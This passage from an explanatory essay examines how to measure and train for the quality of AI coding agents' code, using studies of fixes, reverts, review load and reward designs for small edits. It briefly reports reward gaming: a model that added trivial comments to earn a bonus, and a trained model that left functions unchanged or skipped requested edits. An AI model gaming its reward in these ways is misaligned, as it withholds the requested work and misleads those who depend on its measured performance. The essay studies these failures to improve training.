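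One commit in that data, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Keyword rules count it as a bug fix, but two of three language models classed it as an improvement to working code. In general, the models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. Using the models' labels, corrected for known errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether the code came from supervised agents, Devin or people. The two papers cover different projects and periods, so this doesn't refute Xia and Miller, but it makes the gap they reported less certain.

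Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether each fix repaired a particular earlier change. They first looked for candidate fixes, which were later pull requests that merged within 30 days, were labelled as fixes and touched one of the same files. Then a language model, which they had tested against human judgements, read each pair to verify the fix. In the full set of agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one.

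The comparison between agents and people covers a shorter period that includes both groups. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent pull requests and 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of each change, so agent code may have needed more fixes partly because of what people asked agents to do. The same agent product that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent code, though a person may well have requested them.

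The two studies' results agree in direction, even though they used different data and different ways of identifying a fix. I would give them more weight than the churn figures because they count fixes, which are usually a burden on someone. In both studies, the great majority of merged agent code needed no such repair during the study period.

### Reverts differ by product

Sometimes a project removes a change altogether. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days:

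| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed reliably from people, in opposite directions. An average over "AI code" would have hidden this.

The ranking may reflect differences in projects and tasks as much as differences between the agents. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories that also contained 9,750 agent pull requests. The table includes 17,756 Codex pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from repositories with no human comparison. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of commit messages and checked only the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses rewrites that the commit messages don't mention, and it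 could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file.

Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that ends in July 2025. Their results overlap and describe agents that are now well out of date. Xia and Miller's data runs to May 2026.

### Churn as a training signal

These records could be used to lower an agent's reward according to the share of its lines that later change, but this can favor code that needs more edits. In the get_port example, changing the default port to 9090 means editing the only line that the short version added, so its churn is 100%. The long version needs edits to three of its 13 lines, so its churn is only 23%. Basing the penalty on the number of edited lines instead would at least rank the two correctly.

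Kraishan's churn measure has the same weakness. It counts follow-up commits per 100 lines changed in the pull request, so a larger pull request scores lower for the same number of commits. The median score was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52. Three follow-up commits to each would give scores of 0.6 and 5.8, so size alone could account for nearly all of the gap. Rewarding agents for a low score would therefore encourage them to write longer changes.

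People change code to add features or adapt it to new surroundings as well as to fix faults, so Rahman and colleagues deliberately treat a modification as neutral. Developers may also delete a prototype once they have learned what they needed from it, or merge two duplicate functions. Measuring faults by the number of edited lines would wrongly include all these changes. Harding likewise writes that churn is far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code". Code that is easy to remove will tend to be removed more often, so a penalty on deletion would discourage agents from writing it.

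Code can also survive because developers neglect it. Harding and Kloster argue that duplicated code often stays because understanding it well enough to delete it takes so much willpower. Someone who can't tell whether the None checks in the long get_port matter will probably leave them alone. According to GitClear's 2026 figures, as reported by LeadDev, changes to code untouched for over a year have fallen by 74% since 2023. On a survival curve, that drop would look like an improvement in old code, but it could equally mean that developers have stopped maintaining it.

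Verified fixes are a better signal, but they are hard to use in training. Half of those that arrive within 30 days take more than a week. More importantly, nobody merges an agent's training attempts, so there is no record of later fixes to them. Training would need a model that predicts repairs from the code alone.

Rahman and colleagues tried something close to this, predicting whether a file with agent code would later be modified. They scored the predictions by how often a modified file ranked above an unmodified one, where guessing gives 0.5. A model given the code scored 0.70, while one given only the file's size and recent changes scored 0.78. The file's size and history therefore predicted modification better than the code itself did. Agents can partly choose which file their code goes in, and a reward for predicted survival could distort that choice. In *Revisiting*, lines in newly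 created files changed at a little over half the rate of other lines, so such a reward could teach agents to create a new file when they should extend an existing function.

Fix rates look more useful for checking agents after release. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of its agent, which would even out differences in tasks, and compare the rates of verified fixes a month after merging. It would need about 2,500 merged pull requests from each version, or more if many came from the same repositories, to reliably detect a gap the size of the one between 3.68% and 2.34%.

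## How much human attention does agent code take?

Version-control records leave out the work people do before a merge. Reviewers read each change, ask for corrections and sometimes turn it down. Even code that nobody edits again has taken some of their time. Agents can add to that work by producing more changes or changes that are harder to check.

### Review at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, whose software shows firms what their engineering teams are doing. The data combine pull requests from services such as GitHub, tasks from trackers such as Jira, calendar entries and records of AI use. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the 14 November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, between January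 2021 and August 2026.

Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences, as He and colleagues did for Cursor. They compare firms that adopted agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways. They argue that security checks, legal approval and trials take some firms much longer than others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but as with Cursor, adoption may coincide with other changes.

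Woodruff gives these effects of adopting agents from the November revision:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |

Resolved issues measure finished work, because an issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product. The 13.7% increase is borderline statistically significant. Issues could also have become bigger, which would hide some of the gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this in their August version by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. In that version, they also found that a larger share of code updates needed revisions after agents arrived.

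*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a separate study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found a similar drop in gains between writing code and releasing it. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Its explanation is also that people remain a bottleneck later in the process, though these figures don't show which step causes the delay.

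### Waiting time and reading time

A pull request can wait a long time for approval without taking up much of anyone's attention. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from submission to approval is

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of pull requests the reviewer can handle in a day and *λ* is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can handle 10 and gets 6, the average is a quarter of a day. If 35.7% more arrive, the reviewer gets 8.14 and the average rises to 1/1.86 = 0.54 days. The delay more than doubles, although each pull request takes exactly as long to read as before.

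Chen and Stratton's estimates of labour are closer to a measure of human attention. According to Woodruff, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Adjusted for the growth in pull requests, review labour rose by only about 6% per pull request (1.434/1.357). Per resolved issue, it rose by about 26% (1.434/1.137). Dividing one average effect by another is rough, and the per-issue figure is also subject to the uncertainty about finished work. But these results suggest that much of the extra delay is time spent waiting, and that the extra reading comes mostly from the number of pull requests.

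Whether the firms' engineers saved time overall depends on *x*, the share of their combined coding and review time that went to review before. The time saved on coding equals the extra review time when 0.227 × (1 − *x*) = 0.434 × *x*, which gives *x* = 0.34. A team that spent less than about a third of this time on review would save time overall. The engineers who save time may not be the ones who do the extra review, though, because often only a few can review a difficult part of the system. In the firms' data, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews.

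### Why review takes longer

In Chen and Stratton's model, agents can burden reviewers by producing more code or by producing worse drafts. The growth in comments points to worse drafts. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request was only about 6% longer, but it drew 38.6% more comments.

Other data show much larger pull requests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures for over 10,000 developers from Faros AI, another company that analyses engineering work. On teams with high AI adoption, pull request size grew by 154% and review time by 91%. The increase in size alone could explain the longer reviews.

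The extra comments at the Jellyfish firms may have causes other than worse drafts. Some firms may have tightened their rules. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. Such a rule delays every AI-generated change, including the good ones. Reviewers may also have become more suspicious of code from agents, or have had to ask more questions because the person who submitted the code could not explain it.

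These explanations have different consequences for training. If reviewers object to bugs, better tests would help. If they object to needless code, a complexity penalty could reduce their work. If the company's rules require a senior engineer's approval regardless of the code, simpler code would take less time to read but wouldn't shorten the wait for that engineer. Company-wide averages of comments and approval times can't distinguish these cases.

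The extra review may have kept faults out of the product. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers were catching problems. Woodruff also notes that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if reviewing continues at its current pace. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Automation has not yet removed this limit, because people still did most of the reviewing even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. The projections depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a change that is quick to check could be worth more to a firm than one that was quick to write.

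### Changes that pass the tests but not the reviewer

An experiment published in March 2026 shows in more detail what reviewers object to. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches for the same kind of task, without being told which changes came from a model.

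Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did on only one of 27 issues.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged every one. To adjust for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and a maintainer would merge 24 of those changes, the adjusted merge rate is 24%/0.68 = 35%, which is 25 points below the test score.

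The real results were close to this example. Across five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes needed only small corrections. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. When the researchers counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

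The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Needless complexity could only fall under low quality, which also covers code that ignores the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more acceptable changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes failed on quality alone. A model can therefore get better at passing tests without producing much more code that a maintainer would accept. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

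Each agent had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, which made the task harder than ordinary work. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made it easier. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. The researchers used one agent setup and models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which are now out of date. They do not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and they expect better prompts could fix many of the quality problems.

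The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rates, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. It is therefore unclear whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer was growing.

The 68% figure means that a single maintainer's decision, used as a reward, would have counted against about a third of the changes that a project had already accepted. Training on reviewers' verdicts would therefore need several opinions per change, or a more detailed judgement than accept or reject.

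### Looser review in projects without agents

Reviewers can also respond to a large number of changes by reading less carefully, which would save review time now and perhaps add maintenance work later. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, looked for this among 669 developers in 103 repositories from the AIDev collection. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived.

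Awan compared these developers with 228 others from repositories without agent activity, found the same loosening there, and so attributes it to wider changes in software development. From a before-and-after comparison alone, the loosening would have looked like an effect of agents. However, developers in the control group may have used chatbots or autocomplete, which can leave no sign in a pull request, so the comparison isolates the effect of visible agents better than the effect of AI in general.

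The largest change Awan links to agents is that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Testing also improved slightly on all three measures, and coding effort stayed the same. Awan interprets the longer descriptions as better documentation. They could save a reviewer time by explaining an unfamiliar change, but they also give the reviewer more to read, and an agent-written description is no evidence that the person submitting the change understands it.

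Reviewers got faster in Awan's study but slower in Chen and Stratton's. The settings differ. AIDev covers open-source projects up to July 2025, while Chen and Stratton's data run a year longer and come from companies that track their engineers' work. Approval time is an ambiguous measure in any case, because a quick approval may mean that the change was easy to understand or that nobody tried to understand it.

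### Cognitive debt

A team can merge a change, see it work and still not understand it. Cognitive debt has become a common term for the problems that this lack of understanding causes later. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab introduced the term to a wide audience in 2025 with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an experiment on essay writing. They use it for mental effort that people put off by relying on an AI system, which harms their own thinking later. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who wrote with ChatGPT could not correctly quote from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of the 18 who wrote without any tool. The groups were small and the task was not programming, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large the effect is in software.

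Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering, applied the term "cognitive debt" to development teams in February 2026. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt in Storey's sense builds up when developers lose track of what the program is meant to do, how its parts fit together and why they built it that way. Storey describes a student team that could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. None of the students could explain the design decisions, which was a deeper problem than the messy code they first blamed.

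Simple code can have this kind of debt too. The short version of get_port is easy to read, but it doesn't record why the default is port 8080 or which other program depends on that number. A complexity penalty would give an agent no reason to explain the choice, and would discourage an explanation if it counted comments as added lines.

Experiments on programmers support the basic concern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. People who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than people who handed it the work. This fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that students understood less of a program that an agent had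 edited for them.

Both experiments tested the people who had asked for the code. Reviewers and later maintainers know even less about it at the start, having seen neither the request nor the agent's steps. But they have always had to read other people's code, so the relevant comparison is with a colleague's code, and neither experiment measured how much harder the agent's is to understand.

### Do complexity scores track human effort?

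A reward needs a number that a program can calculate, and code complexity scores are the obvious candidates. Patel and colleagues found that such scores did not predict whether agents would succeed at a later task. The scores could still predict how hard people find the code, and researchers have tested this directly.

The best-known negative result is *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues. In the extended version of the study, 63 developers read Java methods, reported whether they understood them and answered questions that tested their understanding. The researchers compared the resulting 444 evaluations, which included the time each developer took, with 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developers. No single measure captured understandability, including those designed to assess readability or complexity. Combining several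 measures in a statistical model helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use.

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), by Marvin Muñoz Barón and colleagues, reported a more favourable result for one score, cognitive complexity. The researchers took about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier experiments, calculated the score for each piece, and combined the correlations between the scores and measures of understanding. Code with higher scores took people longer to understand, and they rated it as harder. Results were mixed for how correctly people answered questions about the code and for physical measurements such as brain activity.

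This supplies some of the evidence missing from Campbell's white paper, which had relied on programmers' general agreement. However, the score is a less reliable guide to whether readers will misunderstand code than to how much time they will need to read it. This limitation is important because a reader who misunderstands the code may introduce a fault, not just lose time.

Even a fairly strong correlation gives a weak signal for comparing two pieces of code. If the score and the reading time follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the probability that the lower-scoring piece is also the quicker one to read is

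*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/*π*

With *r* = 0.5, this probability is 0.67, so the score picks the wrong piece one time in three. With *r* = 0.1, it is 0.53, barely better than chance.

Researchers in these experiments mostly compared unrelated pieces of code, some of which did harder jobs than others. Longer code takes more time to read and usually has more branches, so length may account for part of the correlation. A training reward would instead compare several solutions to the same task, where the differences are often smaller. The long and short versions of get_port, with scores of 10 and 0, are an unusually easy case. Two competent solutions that score 3 and 4 are more typical, and these results don't justify rewarding one over the other.

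Random errors would matter less than systematic ones over a whole training run, because they tend to cancel out across thousands of comparisons. For example, cognitive complexity is the same whether a variable is called port or x2, so training on the score would not reward an agent for choosing the better name. Reviewers' time would at least reflect some differences of this kind, but Chen and Stratton's figures show how much of the recorded time can depend on queues and company rules. Timing people as they read alternative solutions to the same task, then testing whether they understood them, would be a more direct measure.

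## Can models be trained to make smaller edits?

Edit size is much easier to measure than reading time, and several groups have trained models to keep edits small. Most of this work is on bugs in a single function, where a correct fix changes a line or two and anything more is probably excess. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) reports the most complete set of experiments, covering measurement, prompting and training.

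### Bugs with a known smallest fix

The study took 400 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, which supplies tests and a correct solution for each. A program then inserted one or two small faults into each solution, such as changing < to <= or ending a loop one step early or late. Tasks were kept only if the faulty version failed its tests. Undoing the faults gives a reference patch that is small by design. The functions average about 10 lines. Half of the reference patches change a single token (one name, keyword, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

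Their main measure is the excess edit distance,

*e* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

where *C* is the faulty code, *M* the model's version and *G* the reference version. The distance *d* is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a faulty function has 100 tokens and the reference patch replaces one, a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces 20 has a distance of 0.20 and an excess of 0.19. That is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu, Lim and Kan found across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

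One task contained an off-by-one error that a one-line patch fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both patches pass the same five tests. Other models got the same input five times each. Among those that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

A model's pass rate is a poor predictor of the size of its edits. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 with high reasoning passed 82.3% with an excess of 0.30. More reasoning made edits smaller in some models and larger in others. Larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

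A language model categorized the 530 most over-edited repairs from five models. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, like those in the long version of get_port. About 63% solved the task in a different way instead of patching the existing code, and 35% changed the function's output or side effects. Changes in behaviour can cause problems beyond extra reading time. In CodeThread, different handling of bad input was associated with later failures.

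### Do people prefer the smaller patch?

Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing patches without knowing which models had written them. In pairs with a clear majority, they found the patch with the lower excess distance easier to review 94.8% of the time and more faithful to the original code 96.9% of the time. Cognitive complexity matched their judgments less often. They found the less complex patch easier to review in 72.7% of the pairs where the two patches' complexity scores differed. Unlike most earlier experiments on complexity scores, this one compared solutions to the same task, as a training reward does.

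The developers gave their impressions, though, and nobody timed them or tested whether they understood the code. The measure can also give a high excess to a valid alternative fix. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with a high excess, a reviewer judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes, and could not decide on the other four.

In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 50 real Java bugs. Their three judges' choices matched character-level edit distance well, but matched the number of changed lines much less. On pairs chosen because the measures disagreed, the line count predicted the judges' choices about as well as chance. The judges were told to prefer patches without unnecessary changes, which favours any measure of edit size, so the line count's poor result is more informative than the edit distance's good one.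 Diff size is a line count, so it counts a one-character correction the same as a completely rewritten line.

### One clause in the prompt

With the basic prompt, Zhu, Lim and Kan asked the model to fix and complete the function. In a second condition, they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the cognitive complexity that the repairs added fell by 26.6%. The average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. The excess of GPT-5.5 with high reasoning fell by nearly half, to 0.159.

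Stricter wording reduced excess editing further. In a test with Qwen3-14B, a limit of three edited lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged. Zhu, Lim and Kan conclude that models can make small repairs but over-edit because they act as if someone had asked for robust code. Training could make the smaller repair the default, so users wouldn't have to ask for it.

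### Four ways to train the preference

For the training experiments, Zhu, Lim and Kan used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and 4,141 programs with one to ten inserted faults each. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference version.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs, discards the failures and trains it on the three with the smallest edits.
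- Preference optimization also starts from eight repairs, and trains the model to favour the smallest passing edit over the largest.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write 16 repairs and scores each on its test result and edit size.

They tested each trained model on the fault types used in its training and on 20 new ones, such as swapping min with max. To check whether the models had kept their general coding ability, they used LiveCodeBench, a broader set of programming problems on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

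| Method | Passes, familiar faults | Passes, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo the particular faults in its training data. On new faults, fewer than half of its repairs passed, and its very low excess was measured only on those. The other three methods had similar pass rates on new faults. Of these, reinforcement learning had roughly half the excess of the other two, and it was the only method of the four that did not reduce general coding ability. It kept its lead when the researchers limited it to eight repairs per program, so extra attempts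 don't explain that lead.

A second version of the experiment, with exactly one fault per program, included the untrained model. On new faults, reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the pass rate went from 74.5% to 75.3%. The researchers got nearly the same effect by keeping the original model fixed and training only a small set of added weights. They take this as a sign that the model is easily picking up a preference for small edits rather than learning a new skill.

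Training also reduced the excess on real bugs in another language. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a 14-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model fixed only about 7% of the bugs and the larger one about 15%, both before and after training, so the comparison covers only a small and probably easy subset.

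### When a working fix scores below a failed one

In the reinforcement learning runs, a repair that passes the tests earns a reward of 0.1 − *e*, where *e* is its excess, and one that fails earns −0.2. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore earns 0.05, but one with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failing repair.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one bug. Two fail, one passes with an excess of 0.05, and one passes with an excess of 0.4. The average reward is −0.1625. Training subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the small repair gets +0.2125, each failure gets −0.0375 and the bulky repair gets −0.1375. The update therefore discourages the bulky repair more strongly than either failure, even though the bulky repair works.

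The long version of get_port would be penalized in the same way. The short change takes six edits to turn an 8-token function body into a 12-token one, a distance of 6/12 = 0.5. The long change takes 50 edits and produces 56 tokens, a distance of 50/56 = 0.89. With the short change as the reference, the long one has an excess of 0.39 and scores −0.29, which is lower than the score for leaving the crash in place.

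If someone makes the same two edits in a 1,000-token function, the distances shrink to 6/1,004 and 50/1,048, the excess is 0.04, and the long change earns 0.06. A reviewer still has the same 13 lines to read. The reward penalizes an edit by the share of the function it changes, but a reader's work depends more on how much changed and how hard it is to follow. The reward also penalizes a renamed variable as much as a new condition. And it treats needlessly changing about a third of a function and failing to fix the bug as equally bad, though nobody derived that equivalence from how long people take to read code.

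A bulky fix may do more harm than a failed attempt if the agent can easily try again, because people will have to maintain the extra code for years. But if an online shop can't take payments, almost any working fix is better than none. A designer who wants every passing repair to score above every failure could multiply the excess by a weight below 0.3, since the excess cannot exceed 1. In these experiments, the large penalty did not lower the pass rate, probably because every bug had a small fix for the model to find.

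Zhu, Lim and Kan also trained the model with parts of the reward removed or changed, and tested it on new faults:

| Reward | Passes | Excess | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Edit size alone works surprisingly well because the researchers built tasks in which the smallest edit that resembles the reference is also correct. When the reward included the cognitive complexity score, the model added more complexity than when it was trained on correctness alone, which is troubling for anyone who wants to penalize complexity directly. The researchers suspect that the score is too coarse for local repairs, since many competing repairs of a one-token fault have identical scores. The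 experiment covered one small model and fixes that needed no new structure, so a complexity penalty could still work on larger tasks.

### A penalty too small to make failure pay

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on correctness made larger edits as training went on. Their pass rate rose, but by the end they were changing more than 60% of the program's lines. In these experiments, a pass/fail reward encouraged needless changes even though it didn't measure edit size.

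Their method, PRepair, first has the model insert bugs into correct programs to create its own training tasks. The model then attempts each bug several times. A failed attempt earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − *β* × *σ*((*c* − mean) / sd)

Here *c* is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program. The mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of *c* across the correct attempts at the same bug. The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the main Python run, *β* was 0.05, and the penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts were correct. A correct attempt earns 0.987 if its edit is one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.963 if it is one standard deviation larger.

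No correct attempt can earn less than 0.95, so the model never does better by failing. Small differences in reward still affect training because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of attempts. When every attempt in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of edit size.

The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on Python and Verilog, a language for designing chips. A fix counts as "small" if it is correct and changes no more lines than the known fix.

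| Method | Python, correct | Python, small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

On Verilog code, the reward for correctness produced many more working fixes, but only about one attempt in twelve was both correct and small. PRepair matched the gain in correctness, and nearly all of its correct fixes were small. The accuracy threshold made little difference in a Python test, but raising *β* to 0.25 reduced both correctness and the share of small fixes.

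PRepair's reward doesn't require a reference patch, which would be an advantage on tasks where nobody knows the smallest solution. But it only compares a model's attempts with one another, so if they all over-edit by the same amount, none is singled out for a penalty. Ke and colleagues also acknowledge the problem with measuring edits as proportions. Changing 1 line of 3 is penalized as much as changing 10 lines of 30, though the second is more work for a reader.

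Other systems limit or weight the penalty differently. *BoostAPR* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a fixed cap. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a deployed model that merges suggested code into a file and whose reward penalizes unintended changes more heavily than other errors. Rewarding more edits can backfire quickly. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a bonus for answers with several patches led the model to add trivial comments.

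### Learning from examples and from bug locations

Yang and colleagues changed supervised fine-tuning instead of using a reward. Their method, PAFT, lines up each buggy program with its fixed version and finds the tokens that stay the same. During training, errors on those tokens count twice as much as errors on the rest, so the model learns to copy code that doesn't need to change. In one Java bug, a loop stops at the first invalid option instead of skipping it, and the right fix is to change "break" to "continue". The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning fixed the bug but also added an unneeded check for empty values, while the PAFT model changed only that one word.

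On Defects4J, PAFT raised the pass rate of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 5.8% to 10.1%, compared with 6.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The average size of a passing edit fell from 142.9 characters to 80.7. Asking the untrained model for a minimal change raised its pass rate to 8.3% but did not shrink its edits. Counting the copied tokens four times instead of twice made the results worse, apparently because the model then learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

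Fine-tuning with PAFT on 1,535 fixes to programming exercises improved results on bugs from real projects. So fine-tuning on examples can work on new faults, even though it failed to for Zhu, Lim and Kan, whose training faults all came from a short list that a model could memorize.

*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaPatcher, which splits program repair between two models. The first takes a failing test and a record of how the variables changed as the program ran, and marks the lines that may be faulty. The second uses those marks to repair the program. It is trained on pairs of repairs in which the preferred one is correct and changes less of the code. With CodeLlama in both roles, 32.0% of the repaired programs passed and 57.2% of their lines were unchanged, compared with 28.1% and 51.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

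Hardly any of that gain came from the preference training. Without that training, 32.1% of programs passed and 56.8% of lines were unchanged. Identifying which lines to edit seems to have mattered more. When the trained locator marked lines for GPT-4o, which had no special training, the share of unchanged lines rose from 27.4% to 48.7% and the pass rate from 62.8% to 67.6%.

The results favour PAFT and reinforcement learning over AdaPatcher, though the people proposing each alternative ran the comparison themselves. On Defects4J, Yang and colleagues measured a pass rate of 5.9% and an average edit of 112.4 characters for AdaPatcher, both worse than PAFT's. Zhu, Lim and Kan tested AdaPatcher's preference method on their own tasks and measured a pass rate of 71.8% and an excess of 0.064, both worse than with reinforcement learning. Nobody has compared PAFT, PRepair and Zhu, Lim and Kan's reward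 on the same model and bugs.

### From bugs to requested changes

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on changes from real pull requests in the language Rust, still one function at a time. They multiply a score for building and passing tests by

1 / (1 + 0.33 × *D*ₘ/*D*ₕ)

where *D*ₘ measures the size of the model's edit, in characters and lines, and *D*ₕ the size of the developer's. The reference patch thus serves as the baseline, but only through its size. A correct edit as large as the developer's earns 1/1.33 = 0.75.

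Training cut the size of the edits by more than half, and the share that passed all tests rose on functions written by four of the five models in the study. But about 20% of the trained model's answers left the function unchanged, which may be partly due to how the reward is calculated. The test score gives 0.2 for building, up to 0.4 for the old tests and up to 0.4 for the new ones, so an unchanged function that still builds and passes the old tests gets almost 0.6. A correct edit gets less than that once *D*ₘ is more than about twice *D*ₕ. Zhong and colleagues also saw the trained model skip requested edits that looked minor, such as applying a new name throughout a function.

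A large diff is weaker evidence of needless code when a model works in a whole repository. Goel and colleagues found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may want. When only code was counted, the ratio of the model's changed lines to the developers' was 0.86. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are larger and mostly ask for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits, but the share of code needed to pass the tests was about the same for agents and developers. A penalty on the whole diff would discourage tests along with needless code.

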